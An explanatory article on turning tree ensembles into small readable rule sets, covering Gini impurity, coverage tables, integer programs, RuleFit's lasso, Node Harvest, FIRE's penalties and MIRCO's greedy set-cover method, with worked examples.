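# Extracting rules from tree ensembles and using mathematical programming to interpret or boost them

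## Trees, ensembles, rules and optimisation models

A tree ensemble is a predictor that combines many decision trees. For two decades, ensembles have been among the most accurate predictors on tables of data, with one row per patient or loan and one column per measured variable. But nobody can read them, because a single decision tree amounts to a short list of if-then rules, while an ensemble of several hundred trees amounts to tens of thousands. Statisticians and operations researchers therefore define mathematically what a good small set of these rules would be and use a solver to pick it. Related methods use the same mathematics to decide which new rules or trees to grow to make the predictor more accurate.

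### How a tree becomes a set of rules

A decision tree sorts samples through a series of yes-or-no tests. Take an invented tree that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. The test at the root, the top of the tree, is whether the borrower's income is at most 30 (in thousands a year). Borrowers who pass go on to a test of whether their debts are at most 5. The others go on to a test of whether they have spent at most one year in their current job. After two tests every borrower has reached one of four end points, the leaves. Each leaf carries a prediction, which is the commonest outcome among the training samples that ended up there, or their average if the outcome is a number. Reading from the root down to each leaf gives four sentences:

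- R1: if income ≤ 30 and debt ≤ 5, the borrower repays.
- R2: if income ≤ 30 and debt > 5, the borrower defaults.
- R3: if income > 30 and time in job ≤ 1, the borrower defaults.
- R4: if income > 30 and time in job > 1, the borrower repays.

This list contains everything in the tree. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) write out a tree of the same shape in the same way and define a rule as the ordered conditions along one path. Some methods also accept paths that stop before a leaf, so "if income ≤ 30, the borrower defaults" would count as a rule.

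The algorithm that grows the tree has to choose the tests, and it usually does so by looking for groups in which one class dominates. A common yardstick is the Gini impurity. If a share p₁ of the samples in a group belongs to class 1, a share p₂ to class 2, and so on up to class K, then

Gini impurity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²).

Suppose R2 covers ten borrowers in the training data, of whom eight defaulted and two repaid. Its impurity is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. A rule whose borrowers all defaulted would score 0, and an even split would score 0.5, the worst possible with two classes. Suppose also that the twenty borrowers with low incomes were evenly divided between defaulters and repayers before the debt test. If the test separates them into one group of eight defaulters and two repayers and another of two defaulters and eight repayers, the impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.32. The standard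 algorithm picks the test with the largest such fall, splits the data, and repeats the search in each part. It never goes back to check whether a worse first test would have led to a better tree.

### Forests, boosting and the number of rules

Single trees are unstable. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) reported that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. A random forest makes use of this instability. The algorithm grows many trees, each on a randomly altered copy of the training data, and considers only a few randomly chosen variables at each node. To classify a new sample, the forest picks the class that the most trees predict. For a numerical outcome, it averages the trees' predictions. On a letter-recognition data set, Breiman's forest had a test error of 3.4%, compared with 12.4% for a single tree.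 The gain was smaller on a diabetes data set, where the error fell from 25.3% to 24.2%.

Boosting grows trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Say a house is worth 300 and the first tree predicts 250. The second tree is trained on the remaining errors. For this house the error is 50, and the tree might predict 30, which brings the total to 280. The third tree then starts from an error of 20. In classification, many boosting algorithms do something similar by giving misclassified samples more weight before growing the next tree.

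Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Forests are hard to interpret because they contain so many rules. A tree of depth 6 has at most six tests on any path and therefore up to 2⁶ = 64 leaves, so 500 such trees hold up to 32,000 leaf rules, or up to 63,000 rules if we also count paths that stop before a leaf. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income from a survey of 4,000 Americans, first with a tree that takes four sentences to explain and then with a boosted ensemble of 500 trees of depth 6. On data kept out of training, the small tree had an R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for) of 0.28, and the ensemble had 0.55.

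The A+ for prediction needs updating because of tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that their developers train in advance, often on artificial tables, and that then predict on a new table without being fitted to it. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on one such model, says that over the past year these models have displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. It also reports that TabPFN-3 beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables of up to a million rows. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models, including an earlier TabPFN but not TabPFN-3, on 142 data sets. It found foundation models level or ahead on up to 100,000 rows, but trees and conventional neural networks still led on larger tables and on grouped data, where the task is to predict for, say, a hospital that is absent from the training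 data. A foundation model has no root-to-leaf paths to extract, so tree ensembles remain the natural source for anyone who wants rules.

### The rule pool and the coverage table

The candidate rules taken from an ensemble form the rule pool. An optimisation model mostly needs a record of which rules apply to which samples, rather than the meaning of the rules. This record is a table with one row per training sample and one column per rule. An entry is 1 if the sample satisfies all of the rule's conditions, in which case the rule covers the sample, and 0 otherwise. The table below has three borrowers, all of whom defaulted, and six rules. R1 to R4 come from the tree above. R5 and R6 come from other trees in the ensemble, and both predict default. R5 applies if time in job ≤ 1 and debt > 5, and R6 applies if income ≤ 45 and age ≤ 30.

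| Borrower | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: income 20, debt 8, 3 years in job, aged 24 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben: income 25, debt 12, half a year in job, aged 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo: income 40, debt 9, half a year in job, aged 28 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has exactly one 1 under R1 to R4, because a borrower ends up in exactly one leaf of a tree. If the pool contained all the leaf rules of 500 trees, each row would have 500 ones, and nearly all of them would be redundant for anyone who wants a single reason for a prediction.

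The table can also record whether the rules are right. *Forest-ORE* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) uses one table for samples that a rule covers and predicts correctly and another for samples that it covers and gets wrong. These tables are used to compute a rule's confidence, the share of its covered samples that it predicts correctly. R2 in the impurity example, with eight defaulters out of ten, has a confidence of 0.8. Haddouchi and Berrado recompute such figures on the whole training set because each tree in a forest was trained on only its own random sample of the data, and many rules that looked good on that sample turn out to be poor on the full set.

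### Choosing rules as an optimisation problem

In this field, "model" can mean either a machine learning model, which makes predictions, or an optimisation model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes an optimisation model as a precise statement of a problem in terms of decision variables, an objective and constraints. The decision variables are the quantities to be chosen, the objective is the number to minimise or maximise, and the constraints are the conditions that any acceptable answer must meet.

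For the three borrowers, one reasonable problem is to find the fewest rules that together cover everybody. Let z₁ be 1 if R1 goes into the set and 0 if it stays out, and likewise for the other rules. The problem is then:

- minimise z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅ + z₆
- subject to z₂ + z₆ ≥ 1 (for Ana), z₂ + z₅ ≥ 1 (for Ben) and z₃ + z₅ + z₆ ≥ 1 (for Cleo),
- with every z equal to 0 or 1.

Each constraint is one row of the coverage table. No single rule covers all three borrowers, so the best solution uses two, such as R2 and R5. *Rule Covering for Interpretation and Boosting* (Birbil, Edali and Yüceoğlu, 2020) solves a problem of this form for whole forests and adds a penalty for impure rules to the objective.

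This is an integer program, because the variables must be whole numbers. In a linear program, the variables may take fractional values, and the objective and constraints are weighted sums of them. Dropping the whole-number requirement from an integer program gives its LP relaxation. In the example, the relaxation sets z₂, z₅ and z₆ to one half each. Every borrower then has two half-rules, which satisfies the constraints at a total of 1.5. Fractional values can serve as weights in a vote, but they are of no use for choosing rules for a list that somebody will read. No whole-number solution can have a total below 1.5, so at least two rules are necessary, which proves that the two-rule answer above is optimal. Solvers for integer programs rely on such bounds to discard large numbers of combinations without trying them. Solving a linear program also gives a dual variable for each constraint,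 which measures how much the optimal total would change if the constraint were changed slightly. Some methods use these values to guide the growth of new rules.

Linear programs are easy to solve even when they are large. Many integer programs, including the covering problem, are NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only moderately with its size. However, Vidal and Ferry cite measurements in which solvers for mixed-integer linear programs have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through both better algorithms and better hardware. When an exact answer still takes too long, a quick approximate method can be used instead. Some rule-selection models are quadratic rather than linear because their objectives include squared errors, but their variables and constraints serve the same purpose.

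Starting from an ensemble leaves a solver far fewer rules to search than if it considered every possible rule. For each of 20 yes-or-no variables, a rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore the variable, which makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. Numerical variables with many possible thresholds add far more. The 500 trees of depth 6 offer at most 32,000 rules, and the tree-growing algorithm has already chosen their conditions because they help to separate the outcomes.

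The drawback is that the solver's choice is optimal only among the rules in the pool. If the best short rule begins with a test that looks unpromising on its own, the tree-growing algorithm may never have produced it, in which case the solver cannot select it. Vidal and Ferry report that several studies gained a few percentage points of accuracy on new data by replacing step-by-step tree growth with a search for the best whole tree. These comparisons of single trees suggest that step-by-step growth loses something, though a pool drawn from hundreds of randomised trees probably loses less. The pool also depends partly on chance in the training sample because, as Breiman pointed out, a slightly different sample produces different trees, which give the solver different rules to choose from.

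### Predicting the outcome and explaining the ensemble

A small set of rules can replace a tree ensemble or explain it. A bank that wants to replace its ensemble with something its staff can read needs rules that predict defaults well. An auditor examining an ensemble that the bank will keep using needs rules that show what the ensemble does, including its mistakes. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) judges replacement rules by accuracy and explanatory rules by fidelity. Bonasera and Carrizosa observe that earlier work on extracting rules from tree ensembles compared methods by predictive performance and neglected fidelity, even though much of it presents the rules as a way to interpret the ensemble.

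Accuracy is the share of new samples for which the rules predict the true outcome. For numerical outcomes, R² or the average squared error is used instead. Prediction fidelity is the share of new samples for which the rules give the same prediction as the ensemble, whether or not it is correct. Suppose an ensemble classifies 90 of 100 new borrowers correctly. A rule set that copies all its predictions has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%. Another rule set might also be right 90 times but make its ten mistakes on ten different borrowers. It has the same accuracy, but its fidelity is only 80% because it disagrees with the ensemble on 20 borrowers. The bank could use either rule set, but the second would serve the auditor badly because it misrepresents how the ensemble classifies those 20 borrowers.

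Taking rules from an ensemble also does not guarantee fidelity to it, because most selection methods score the rules against the observed outcomes rather than the ensemble's predictions. One remedy is to fit the rules to those predictions instead, which aims directly at prediction fidelity.

Rules can agree with an ensemble on every prediction and still misrepresent how it makes them. For example, if older borrowers have usually been in their jobs longer, a rule about age can imitate an ensemble that relies mainly on job tenure. Structural fidelity is the degree to which the rules use the same variables and splits as the ensemble. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, measure it by comparing the variables in the simple model with those on which the forest's trees split. Bonasera and Carrizosa instead count the trees that share a full path, or at least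 one condition, with the selected rules. High structural fidelity does not guarantee similar predictions. In two of Mairhöfer and colleagues' simulations, the most representative single tree matched the forest's use of variables better than any other method did, but matched its predictions worst.

Readability is harder to measure, so most papers rely on counts. Liu and colleagues count the rules and the conditions in each rule, while Mairhöfer and colleagues count all the conditions in the model. Haddouchi and Berrado also track overlap, the share of samples that two or more rules cover. If a borrower satisfies three rules with different predictions, the outcome is decided by a vote and no single rule explains it. Putting the rules in a fixed order, so that the first one that applies decides, removes the conflict but makes later rules harder to interpret, because the tenth rule then holds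 only for borrowers who didn't satisfy any of the previous nine. Haddouchi and Berrado cite a 2016 user study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people reasoned much more accurately about unordered sets of rules than about ordered lists.

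## Selecting rules by regression: RuleFit, Node Harvest and FIRE

Optimisation over extracted rules began with linear regression. Each column of the coverage table becomes a 0/1 variable. The regression gives each rule a weight and predicts by adding the weights of the rules that apply, so a rule with zero weight drops out of the model. An ordinary regression would give nearly every rule a nonzero weight. RuleFit, Node Harvest and FIRE, published between 2008 and 2023, use different methods to set most weights to exactly zero.

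### RuleFit and the lasso penalty

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced RuleFit. The method grows a few hundred small trees and takes a rule from every node except the root, which gives 2(t − 1) rules for a tree with t leaves. Write rₖ(x) for the 0/1 variable of rule k and aₖ for its weight. The prediction for sample x is

F(x) = a₀ + a₁r₁(x) + a₂r₂(x) + … + a_K r_K(x),

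and RuleFit picks the weights that

minimise Σᵢ L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_K|).

The loss L measures the error on each training sample, for example the squared difference between outcome and prediction. The second term, the lasso penalty, is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

To see why the lasso penalty produces zeros, suppose a rule covers four houses, and the rest of the model underpredicts each by 10 (in thousands of dollars). If the loss is half the squared error, raising the rule's weight from zero initially reduces the loss at a rate of 4 × 10 = 40 per unit of weight, while the penalty adds λ per unit. If λ is above 40, the penalty exceeds the reduction and the weight stays at exactly zero. If λ is 8, the weight grows until the two rates balance, at 10 − 8/4 = 8. A penalty on squared weights would produce no zeros, because it adds almost nothing for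 a tiny weight, so every rule that helps at all would keep one. The lasso also reduces the weights of the rules it keeps, which statisticians call shrinkage. Here the rule gets a weight of 8, although a weight of 10 would remove the error.

The gain also depends on how many samples the rule covers, so a rule that covers only a few needs a large effect to get a nonzero weight. Friedman and Popescu wanted this because estimates from so few samples are unreliable.

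They choose λ by testing on held-out data, which favours accurate prediction over a short list. In their experiments about 10% of the rules kept a nonzero weight, which is still a lot to read when the pool is large. On a well-known data set of house values in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, RuleFit started from about 2,000 rules and kept 215 terms. Some of these terms were original variables, which RuleFit can include as straight-line terms because a model needs many rules to imitate a straight line. The most important term was one of these, the percentage of "lower status" residents.

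To help a reader find the terms that matter, Friedman and Popescu define the importance of a rule as

Iₖ = |aₖ| √(sₖ(1 − sₖ)),

where sₖ is the share of training samples that the rule covers. The square root is the standard deviation of the rule's 0/1 variable. It is largest for a rule that covers half the samples and close to zero for a rule that covers almost none or almost all. In the Boston model, one rule adds 10.1 to the predicted value but covers only five neighbourhoods, so its importance is 10.1 × 0.099 = 1.00. Another adds just 2.26 but covers 23% of neighbourhoods, and it scores almost the same, 0.95.

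Breaking trees into rules did not reduce accuracy. Friedman and Popescu simulated 100 regression problems with 10,000 samples each and compared RuleFit with two ensembles of 500 six-leaf trees. RuleFit took 5,000 rules from the trees of one of these ensembles and had the lowest error, or close to it, on nearly all the problems. However, these tests did not limit how many rules the lasso could keep.

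### Two nearly identical rules under the lasso

Two of the nine most important terms in the Boston model are nearly identical rules. The first, with a weight of 2.26, applies to neighbourhoods where houses average more than 6.62 rooms and nitric oxide is below 0.67. The second, with a weight of 1.30, has the same nitric oxide limit but a threshold of 6.64 rooms. The two rules differ on about ten neighbourhoods. Their importances are 35 and 19, on a scale where the top term scores 100. A single rule with their combined weight would score about 54 and rank second, whereas the stronger of the two ranks fourth.

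An invented example shows how this happens. Rule A covers five houses, and rule B covers only the first four. Those four sold for 10 above the typical price, and the fifth sold for 5 above. With λ = 8 and the typical price as the fixed starting point, the lasso gives A a weight of 5 and B a weight of 3. The model then predicts 8 above the typical price for the first four houses and 5 above for the fifth, with a total squared error of 16. Rule A alone, with a weight of 9 (the average amount above the typical price for the five houses), would have an error of 20, only slightly more than with both rules.

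The lasso drops B only when λ reaches 20. By then A's weight has shrunk to 5 and the squared error has risen to 100, five times that of the best one-rule model. The lasso does badly when a user insists on a very short list, because the λ that removes redundant rules also shrinks the useful ones.

The choice between the two rules is also fragile. With λ back at 8, the weights depend on the price of the fifth house:

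| Fifth house, above typical price | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |

Whether a reader sees A, B or both therefore depends on one sale. If the two rules covered exactly the same houses, every way of dividing the total weight between them would be equally good. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that such ties essentially never happen when the variables come from a continuous distribution, but this result does not apply to rules, which are 0/1 variables. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for a unique solution, which is that the columns of all the variables in contention are linearly independent. Rules that cover the same houses have identical columns and so fail this condition.

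Tree ensembles produce many such pairs. In *FIRE*, Liu and Mazumder (2023) examined 500 trees of depth 2 and found many pairs of rules with correlations close to 1. Shallow trees have few ways to differ, so many of their rules are nearly the same.

Deep trees also produce so many rules that the regression becomes slow to solve. The usual lasso solver adjusts one weight at a time and cycles through all of them until they stop changing. This is slow even for the five houses, because A and B correct the same errors. The solver first sets A's weight to 7.4 and B's to 0.6, and after ten rounds A's weight has fallen only to 5.3, when its final value is 5. In Liu and Mazumder's timings, a standard implementation of RuleFit did not finish within half an hour on 8,000 rules and 4,338 samples. Bonasera and Carrizosa also note that RuleFit tends to perform poorly on deep trees with highly correlated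 variables.

### Node Harvest: dividing the samples among nodes

Meinshausen (2010), in *Node harvest*, started from the way a single tree works, with each sample in exactly one leaf. Suppose we could pick nodes from many different trees, provided that every training sample still ended up in exactly one of them. Let I_ig be the coverage-table entry for sample i and node g, let μ_g be the average outcome of the training samples in node g, and let w_g be 1 if we pick the node. The most accurate division of the samples then solves

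- minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σ_g w_g μ_g I_ig)²
- subject to Σ_g w_g I_ig = 1 for every sample i,
- with every w_g equal to 0 or 1.

This integer program is NP-hard. Meinshausen keeps the objective and the first constraint but replaces the last line with w_g ≥ 0. The result is a quadratic program, with a squared objective and linear constraints, which standard solvers handle well. In 2010, solving it took under ten seconds on data sets with fewer than 1,000 samples. A random forest of m trees already satisfies the relaxed constraints with a weight of 1/m on each leaf, and Node Harvest looks for better weights than these equal ones.

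Node Harvest predicts the outcome for a new sample by taking the weighted average of the means of the nodes that contain it. In one of Meinshausen's examples, the samples are 250 runs of a climate model with different settings, and the outcome is the change in mean temperature over 50 years. Of 1,000 candidate nodes, 14 kept a non-negligible weight. A new run fell into five of these, with means between 1.94 and 2.30, and the weighted average was 2.014. The root node, which contains every sample, always keeps a weight of at least 0.001, so the prediction for a sample that falls into no other node is the overall average.

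Two constraints together leave most nodes with zero weight, even though the program doesn't limit the number of nodes. The weights of the nodes that cover a sample must add up to one, so a node can gain weight only if other nodes covering the same samples lose it, and no weight can be negative. Suppose two houses sold for 10 and two for 20, and the candidates are the root, with a mean of 15, and one node for each pair. Any weight on the root pulls all four predictions towards 15, so the solver moves weight from the root to the other two nodes until the root's weight reaches zero. In a pool of 1,000 nodes, most reach zero in the same way.

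The constraints also limit the total weight. If node g covers n_g of the n training samples, adding up the constraint over all samples gives Σ w_g n_g = n. The total weight therefore equals one divided by the average share of samples in a node, with each node counted in proportion to its weight. Users who want a simpler model can set a ceiling on this total, which requires larger nodes on average and so indirectly reduces their number. A ceiling of 3 forces the average node to cover at least a third of the samples. On the Boston data, this ceiling reduced the number of nodes from 74 to 40 and raised the unexplained share of the variance from 25% to 28%.

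Node Harvest's predictions are easier to explain than RuleFit's because a node's mean is a simple statistic about a group, such as the share of its patients whose tumours were malignant. A RuleFit weight is a correction that depends on all the other rules in the model. In the example above, Rule A had a weight of 5, although the houses it covers sold for 9 above the typical price on average.

RuleFit tends to be more accurate than Node Harvest unless the data are very noisy. Meinshausen gave both methods the same pool of nodes, each involving at most two variables, and tested them on 15 data sets. RuleFit left less variance unexplained on 11 of them, and an ordinary random forest beat Node Harvest on 13. He then added random noise to the training outcomes, with three times the variance of the outcomes. Node Harvest now came first of five methods on ten data sets, while RuleFit did worse than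 a constant prediction on six. Node Harvest averages over at least five samples, so it cannot fit the noise very closely, whereas RuleFit's weights can. Because the added noise was so large, this result applies mainly to data where the outcome is barely predictable.

With two classes coded as 0 and 1, a node's mean is the share of its samples in class 1, and the same program applies. On breast cancer data, Node Harvest's error was 3.6% and a forest's was 3.3%. When Meinshausen flipped a fifth of the training labels, Node Harvest's error rose to 4.4% and the forest's to 6.0%. The method does not extend to three or more classes. It tends to stay close to the ensemble's structure, at least in regression, where Mairhöfer and colleagues rated its structural fidelity as strong in their 2026 comparison of twelve methods.

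### FIRE: a flatter penalty and a preference for neighbouring leaves

Several statisticians have tried to remove rules without shrinking the good ones. Nalenz and Villani (2018), in *Tree Ensembles with Rule Structured Horseshoe Regularization*, replaced RuleFit's lasso with a Bayesian prior that shrinks noise heavily and leaves strong effects almost untouched. Liu and Mazumder's FIRE pursues the same aim with a different penalty. It minimises

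½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ rⱼ(xᵢ))² + Σⱼ P(wⱼ) + fusion penalty,

where the rules are the leaves of the ensemble and vⱼ is the leaf's own prediction. The penalty on a single weight, known as the minimax concave penalty, is

- P(w) = λ|w| − w²/(2γ) if |w| ≤ γλ,
- P(w) = ½γλ² if |w| is larger.

For small weights, the penalty is nearly the same as the lasso's. As a weight grows, the rate at which its penalty increases falls steadily and reaches zero at γλ, so all larger weights receive the same penalty. The parameter γ must be greater than 1. Very large values turn the penalty back into the lasso, and values near 1 make it almost a fixed amount per selected rule. Liu and Mazumder recommend values near 1 for very short lists.

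In the five-house example, with γ = 1.1, λ = 4.5 and, for simplicity, both leaf predictions equal to 1, the penalty on a weight levels off at 11.1 once the weight passes 4.95. Rule A alone, at its full weight of 9, has a loss of 10 and one penalty, for a total of 21.1. Rules A and B together, each with a weight of 5, fit the houses perfectly but incur two penalties, for a total of 22.3. The first total is lower, so B drops out and A does not shrink.

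However, this penalty is non-convex, so a solver can get stuck. Every small change in the weights from the two-rule solution raises the total, so a solver that reached it would stop there, even though a better solution exists. FIRE therefore finds good solutions but doesn't prove they are the best. The lasso and Node Harvest's quadratic program are convex, so a solver that runs to the end reaches their true minimum.

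The fusion penalty deals with a different aspect of readability. It lines up the leaves of each tree from left to right and adds up the differences between neighbouring weights:

λ_f Σ |wⱼ − wⱼ₋₁|, summed over neighbouring leaves in every tree.

In the borrower tree with leaves R1 to R4, weights of 3, 3, 0 and 0 incur a penalty of 3λ_f because they change only once, while weights of 3, 0, 3 and 0 incur 9λ_f. Both choices keep two rules, but R1 and R2 share the condition "income ≤ 30", whereas R1 and R3 share no condition. Removing neighbouring leaves together also removes tests above them. In Liu and Mazumder's example of a tree with 32 leaves, removing 16 scattered leaves eliminated no tests, whereas removing 16 neighbouring leaves eliminated 13. The penalty is only an approximate measure of shared conditions, since R2 and R3 are also neighbours but lie on opposite sides of the first test.

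The solver treats the weights of one tree as a block. It starts with all weights at zero and repeats two steps:

1. Calculate for each tree how steeply the objective would fall if its weights changed, and pick the steepest.
2. Adjust that tree's weights in five to ten small moves, with all other trees held fixed. Each move follows the slope of the loss and then applies the penalties, using either an explicit formula or a fast exact procedure.

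The solver stops when the objective no longer improves. Deeper trees have more leaves, but the number of blocks stays the same. The choice of tree greatly affects speed. With 250 trees and 7,500 leaves, the solver took 8.5 seconds, compared with 702 seconds when it went through the trees in a fixed order.

Liu and Mazumder also report that their solver is up to 40 times faster than existing ones. To compare solvers on the same problem, they switched off both new penalties and solved RuleFit's lasso problem. With 25,000 rules and 1,316 samples, their solver took 16 seconds and the standard solver took 628 seconds. With more than a million rules from trees of depth 20, their solver took two hours, while the standard solver had not finished after a day.

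The accuracy tests used 25 regression data sets, forests of 500 trees of depth 3, and a limit of fewer than 15 rules. FIRE's test error was lower than RuleFit's by a median of 46%, and 18% lower than that of SIRUS, which keeps the rules that recur most often across a forest. FIRE's error was also 42% lower than that of GLRM, which builds its own rules. The difference fell to 24% when GLRM recalculated its weights after choosing its rules. RuleFit ran without this extra step, so part of the 46% difference probably reflects shrunken weights rather than a poor choice of rules. In the five-house example, recalculating A's weight would cut the lasso's error from 100 to 20.

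When used alone, the new sparsity penalty began to overfit with more rules or deeper trees, but adding the fusion penalty prevented this. The two penalties together beat RuleFit at every number of rules tested. In a case study on census response rates, ten FIRE rules with mild fusion matched the full forest's error of 8.64. Stronger fusion raised the error to 9.44 but left only 13 conditions to read. Eleven RuleFit rules had 33 conditions and an error of 12.42.

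### Outcome types, rule counts and rule length

The original RuleFit handles numerical and two-class outcomes. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (Fokkema, 2017) describes an R package largely based on RuleFit, whose ensembles were both more accurate and sparser than those of the original program on four benchmark data sets. According to *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data* (2019), the package also accepts outcomes with several categories, counts and survival times. Liu and Mazumder tested FIRE only on regression, and Bonasera and Carrizosa think that extending it to classification is far from straightforward.

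None of the three methods lets the user set the number of rules directly. With RuleFit and FIRE, the user solves the problem for a series of λ values and picks a solution with few enough rules. FIRE does this fairly quickly because it starts each solve from the previous solution.

None of the three methods shortens rules, either. FIRE takes its rules only from leaves, so trees of depth 7 give it rules with up to seven conditions, which it must keep whole or discard. RuleFit and Node Harvest also take rules from nodes higher up in the trees, so the pool may contain a shorter version of a rule, but neither objective penalizes long rules more than short ones. Both methods instead limited rule length beforehand, RuleFit by growing trees with about four leaves on average and Node Harvest by admitting only nodes with one or two variables. These limits exclude any pattern that needs more conditions.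 A later model by Liu and colleagues, which can shorten rules as it selects them, outperformed both RuleFit and FIRE by a margin that grew with tree depth.

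## Covering the training data with the fewest rules: MIRCO

RuleFit, Node Harvest and FIRE control the number of rules only indirectly, through a penalty or a ceiling on the weights. MIRCO (minimum rule cover) includes the number of rules in its objective. It is the first of two algorithms in the 2020 paper by Birbil and colleagues; the second, RCBoost, grows new rules to improve a predictor. MIRCO selects or rejects each leaf of a random forest as a rule, without fitting weights, and the selected rules must together cover every training sample.

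### The covering model

MIRCO first collects the leaf rules of all the trees in a trained forest. It then calculates the impurity wⱼ of each rule on the whole training set. If zⱼ is 1 when rule j goes on the list and 0 otherwise, the model is:

- minimise Σⱼ (1 + wⱼ) zⱼ
- subject to Σⱼ zⱼ ≥ 1 for every training sample, where the sum runs over the rules that cover it,
- with every zⱼ equal to 0 or 1.

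Apart from the wⱼ, this is the covering problem of Ana, Ben and Cleo. A rule adds 1 to the objective if all its samples belong to one class, and 1.5 if they are split evenly between two classes. The constraints do not require a covering rule to predict its samples correctly, so errors affect the solution only by raising the impurity.

Without the 1, a pure rule would add nothing to the total the model minimizes, so a list could include any number of them. Deep trees have many pure leaves with only a few samples each, so Birbil and colleagues expected the model to choose many such leaves. One of them, Edali, later measured the effect of the 1 in *Performance analysis of set partitioning formulations on the rule extraction* (2021), using a related model that assigns each training sample to exactly one rule and replaces impurity with the rule's error rate. Adding the 1 reduced the average list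 from 110 rules to 16 on a data set of glass fragments and from 48 to 12 on one of breast tumours. The shorter lists classified new samples no worse. They also left fewer new samples without any rule (7% instead of 21% on the glass data), probably because broader rules leave fewer gaps between them.

### One broad rule or two precise ones

Suppose that samples 1 and 2 are positive, sample 3 is negative, and the pool contains three rules:

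| Rule | Samples covered | Impurity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| D | 1, 2, 3 | 1 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 0.44 | 1.44 |

Rules A and E together classify all three samples correctly, with an objective value of 2.00. The optimal list is rule D alone, because its objective value is only 1.44, even though it misclassifies sample 3 as positive.

This happens with any data. With K classes, Gini impurity cannot exceed 1 − 1/K, which is less than 1. A single rule therefore has an objective value below 2, while two rules have a value of at least 2. If the pool contained a rule that covered every training sample, the optimal list would be that one rule, and it would predict the most common class for every new sample. In longer lists, an extra rule lowers the objective value only if it reduces the list's summed impurity by more than 1. With two classes, three perfect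 rules have an objective value of 3, the same as two rules that are no better than a coin toss.

The cost also doesn't reflect the number of samples a rule misclassifies. A rule that covers ten samples and misclassifies one has an impurity of 0.18, as does a rule that covers 1,000 and misclassifies 100.

MIRCO's accuracy therefore depends on a pool without broad, badly mixed rules. The pool contains only leaves, so it excludes the root of any tree that has made at least one split. The leaves of deep trees are narrow and mostly pure, and many of them are needed to cover the data. Shallower trees have broader and more mixed leaves, which give a shorter but less accurate list. The model has no parameter for trading length against accuracy, so users have to adjust the depth of the trees instead. A simple remedy would be to multiply every impurity by a constant. In the three-sample example, any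 constant above 2.25 would give A and E a lower combined objective value than D.

Birbil and colleagues mention entropy as an alternative to Gini impurity. The entropy of an evenly mixed rule is 1 bit with two classes and 3 bits with eight, so one very mixed rule could add more to the objective than two pure ones. *Rule Generation for Classification* (Lumadjeng, Röber and colleagues, 2021) describes a later framework from Birbil's group that puts classification error directly into the objective and no longer requires the rules to cover every sample.

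### Chvátal's greedy method

Birbil and colleagues note that standard solvers can find the optimum of this NP-hard problem for moderately large cases, but MIRCO uses a fast approximate method that the mathematician Vašek Chvátal analysed in the 1970s. It has three steps:

1. For each rule not yet chosen, divide its cost by the number of still uncovered samples that it would cover. This gives a price per new sample.
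2. Choose the rule with the lowest price and mark its samples as covered. Repeat from step 1 until every sample is covered.
3. Sort the chosen rules by cost and, starting from the most expensive, delete rules as long as the others still cover everything.

Suppose borrowers 1 to 5 defaulted and borrowers 6 to 10 repaid. Rule F covers the five defaulters, rule G covers the five repayers, and rule H covers borrowers 2 to 9, four of each kind. F and G cost 1 each, or 0.20 per borrower. H costs 1.5 but covers eight borrowers, or 0.1875 per borrower, so the method chooses it first. Only borrowers 1 and 10 remain uncovered. F covers one and G covers the other, so the method has to add both, which brings the total cost to 3.5. In step 3 it deletes H, because F and G cover all ten borrowers without it, and the final list has the optimal cost of 2.

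Step 3 can delete rules but cannot exchange them. Suppose the pool also contains rule J, which has a cost of 1.5 and covers only borrowers 1 and 10, one of each kind. After choosing H, the method picks J because it covers both remaining borrowers at 0.75 each, a lower cost per borrower than F or G. The total cost is then 3, and step 3 can delete neither rule because each covers borrowers that the other misses. The list has two rules, like the optimal one, but neither rule predicts better than a coin toss.

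With two classes, a rule's cost ranges only from 1 to 1.5, so a rule that covers more than 1.5 times as many new samples as another always has a lower cost per new sample, however mixed its classes are. The method's early choices therefore depend mainly on coverage, and impurity mostly decides between rules that cover similar numbers of new samples.

Chvátal (1979), in *A Greedy Heuristic for the Set-Covering Problem*, proved a limit on how bad the result can be. If no rule covers more than k samples, the total cost is at most

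1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

times the optimum. Young (2008), in *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms*, gives a short proof. Divide the cost of each chosen rule equally among the samples that it newly covers, so that the shares of all the samples add up to the total cost. Now take any rule from the optimal list, with cost c and k samples. Just before the method covers the first of these samples, all k are uncovered, so this rule is available at a price of c/k. The method picks a rule with that price or a lower one, and the sample's share is therefore at most c/k. By the same reasoning the next sample's share is at most c/(k − 1), and so on up to c for the last. The k shares add up to at most c times the sum above. Repeating this for every rule in the optimal list gives the limit.

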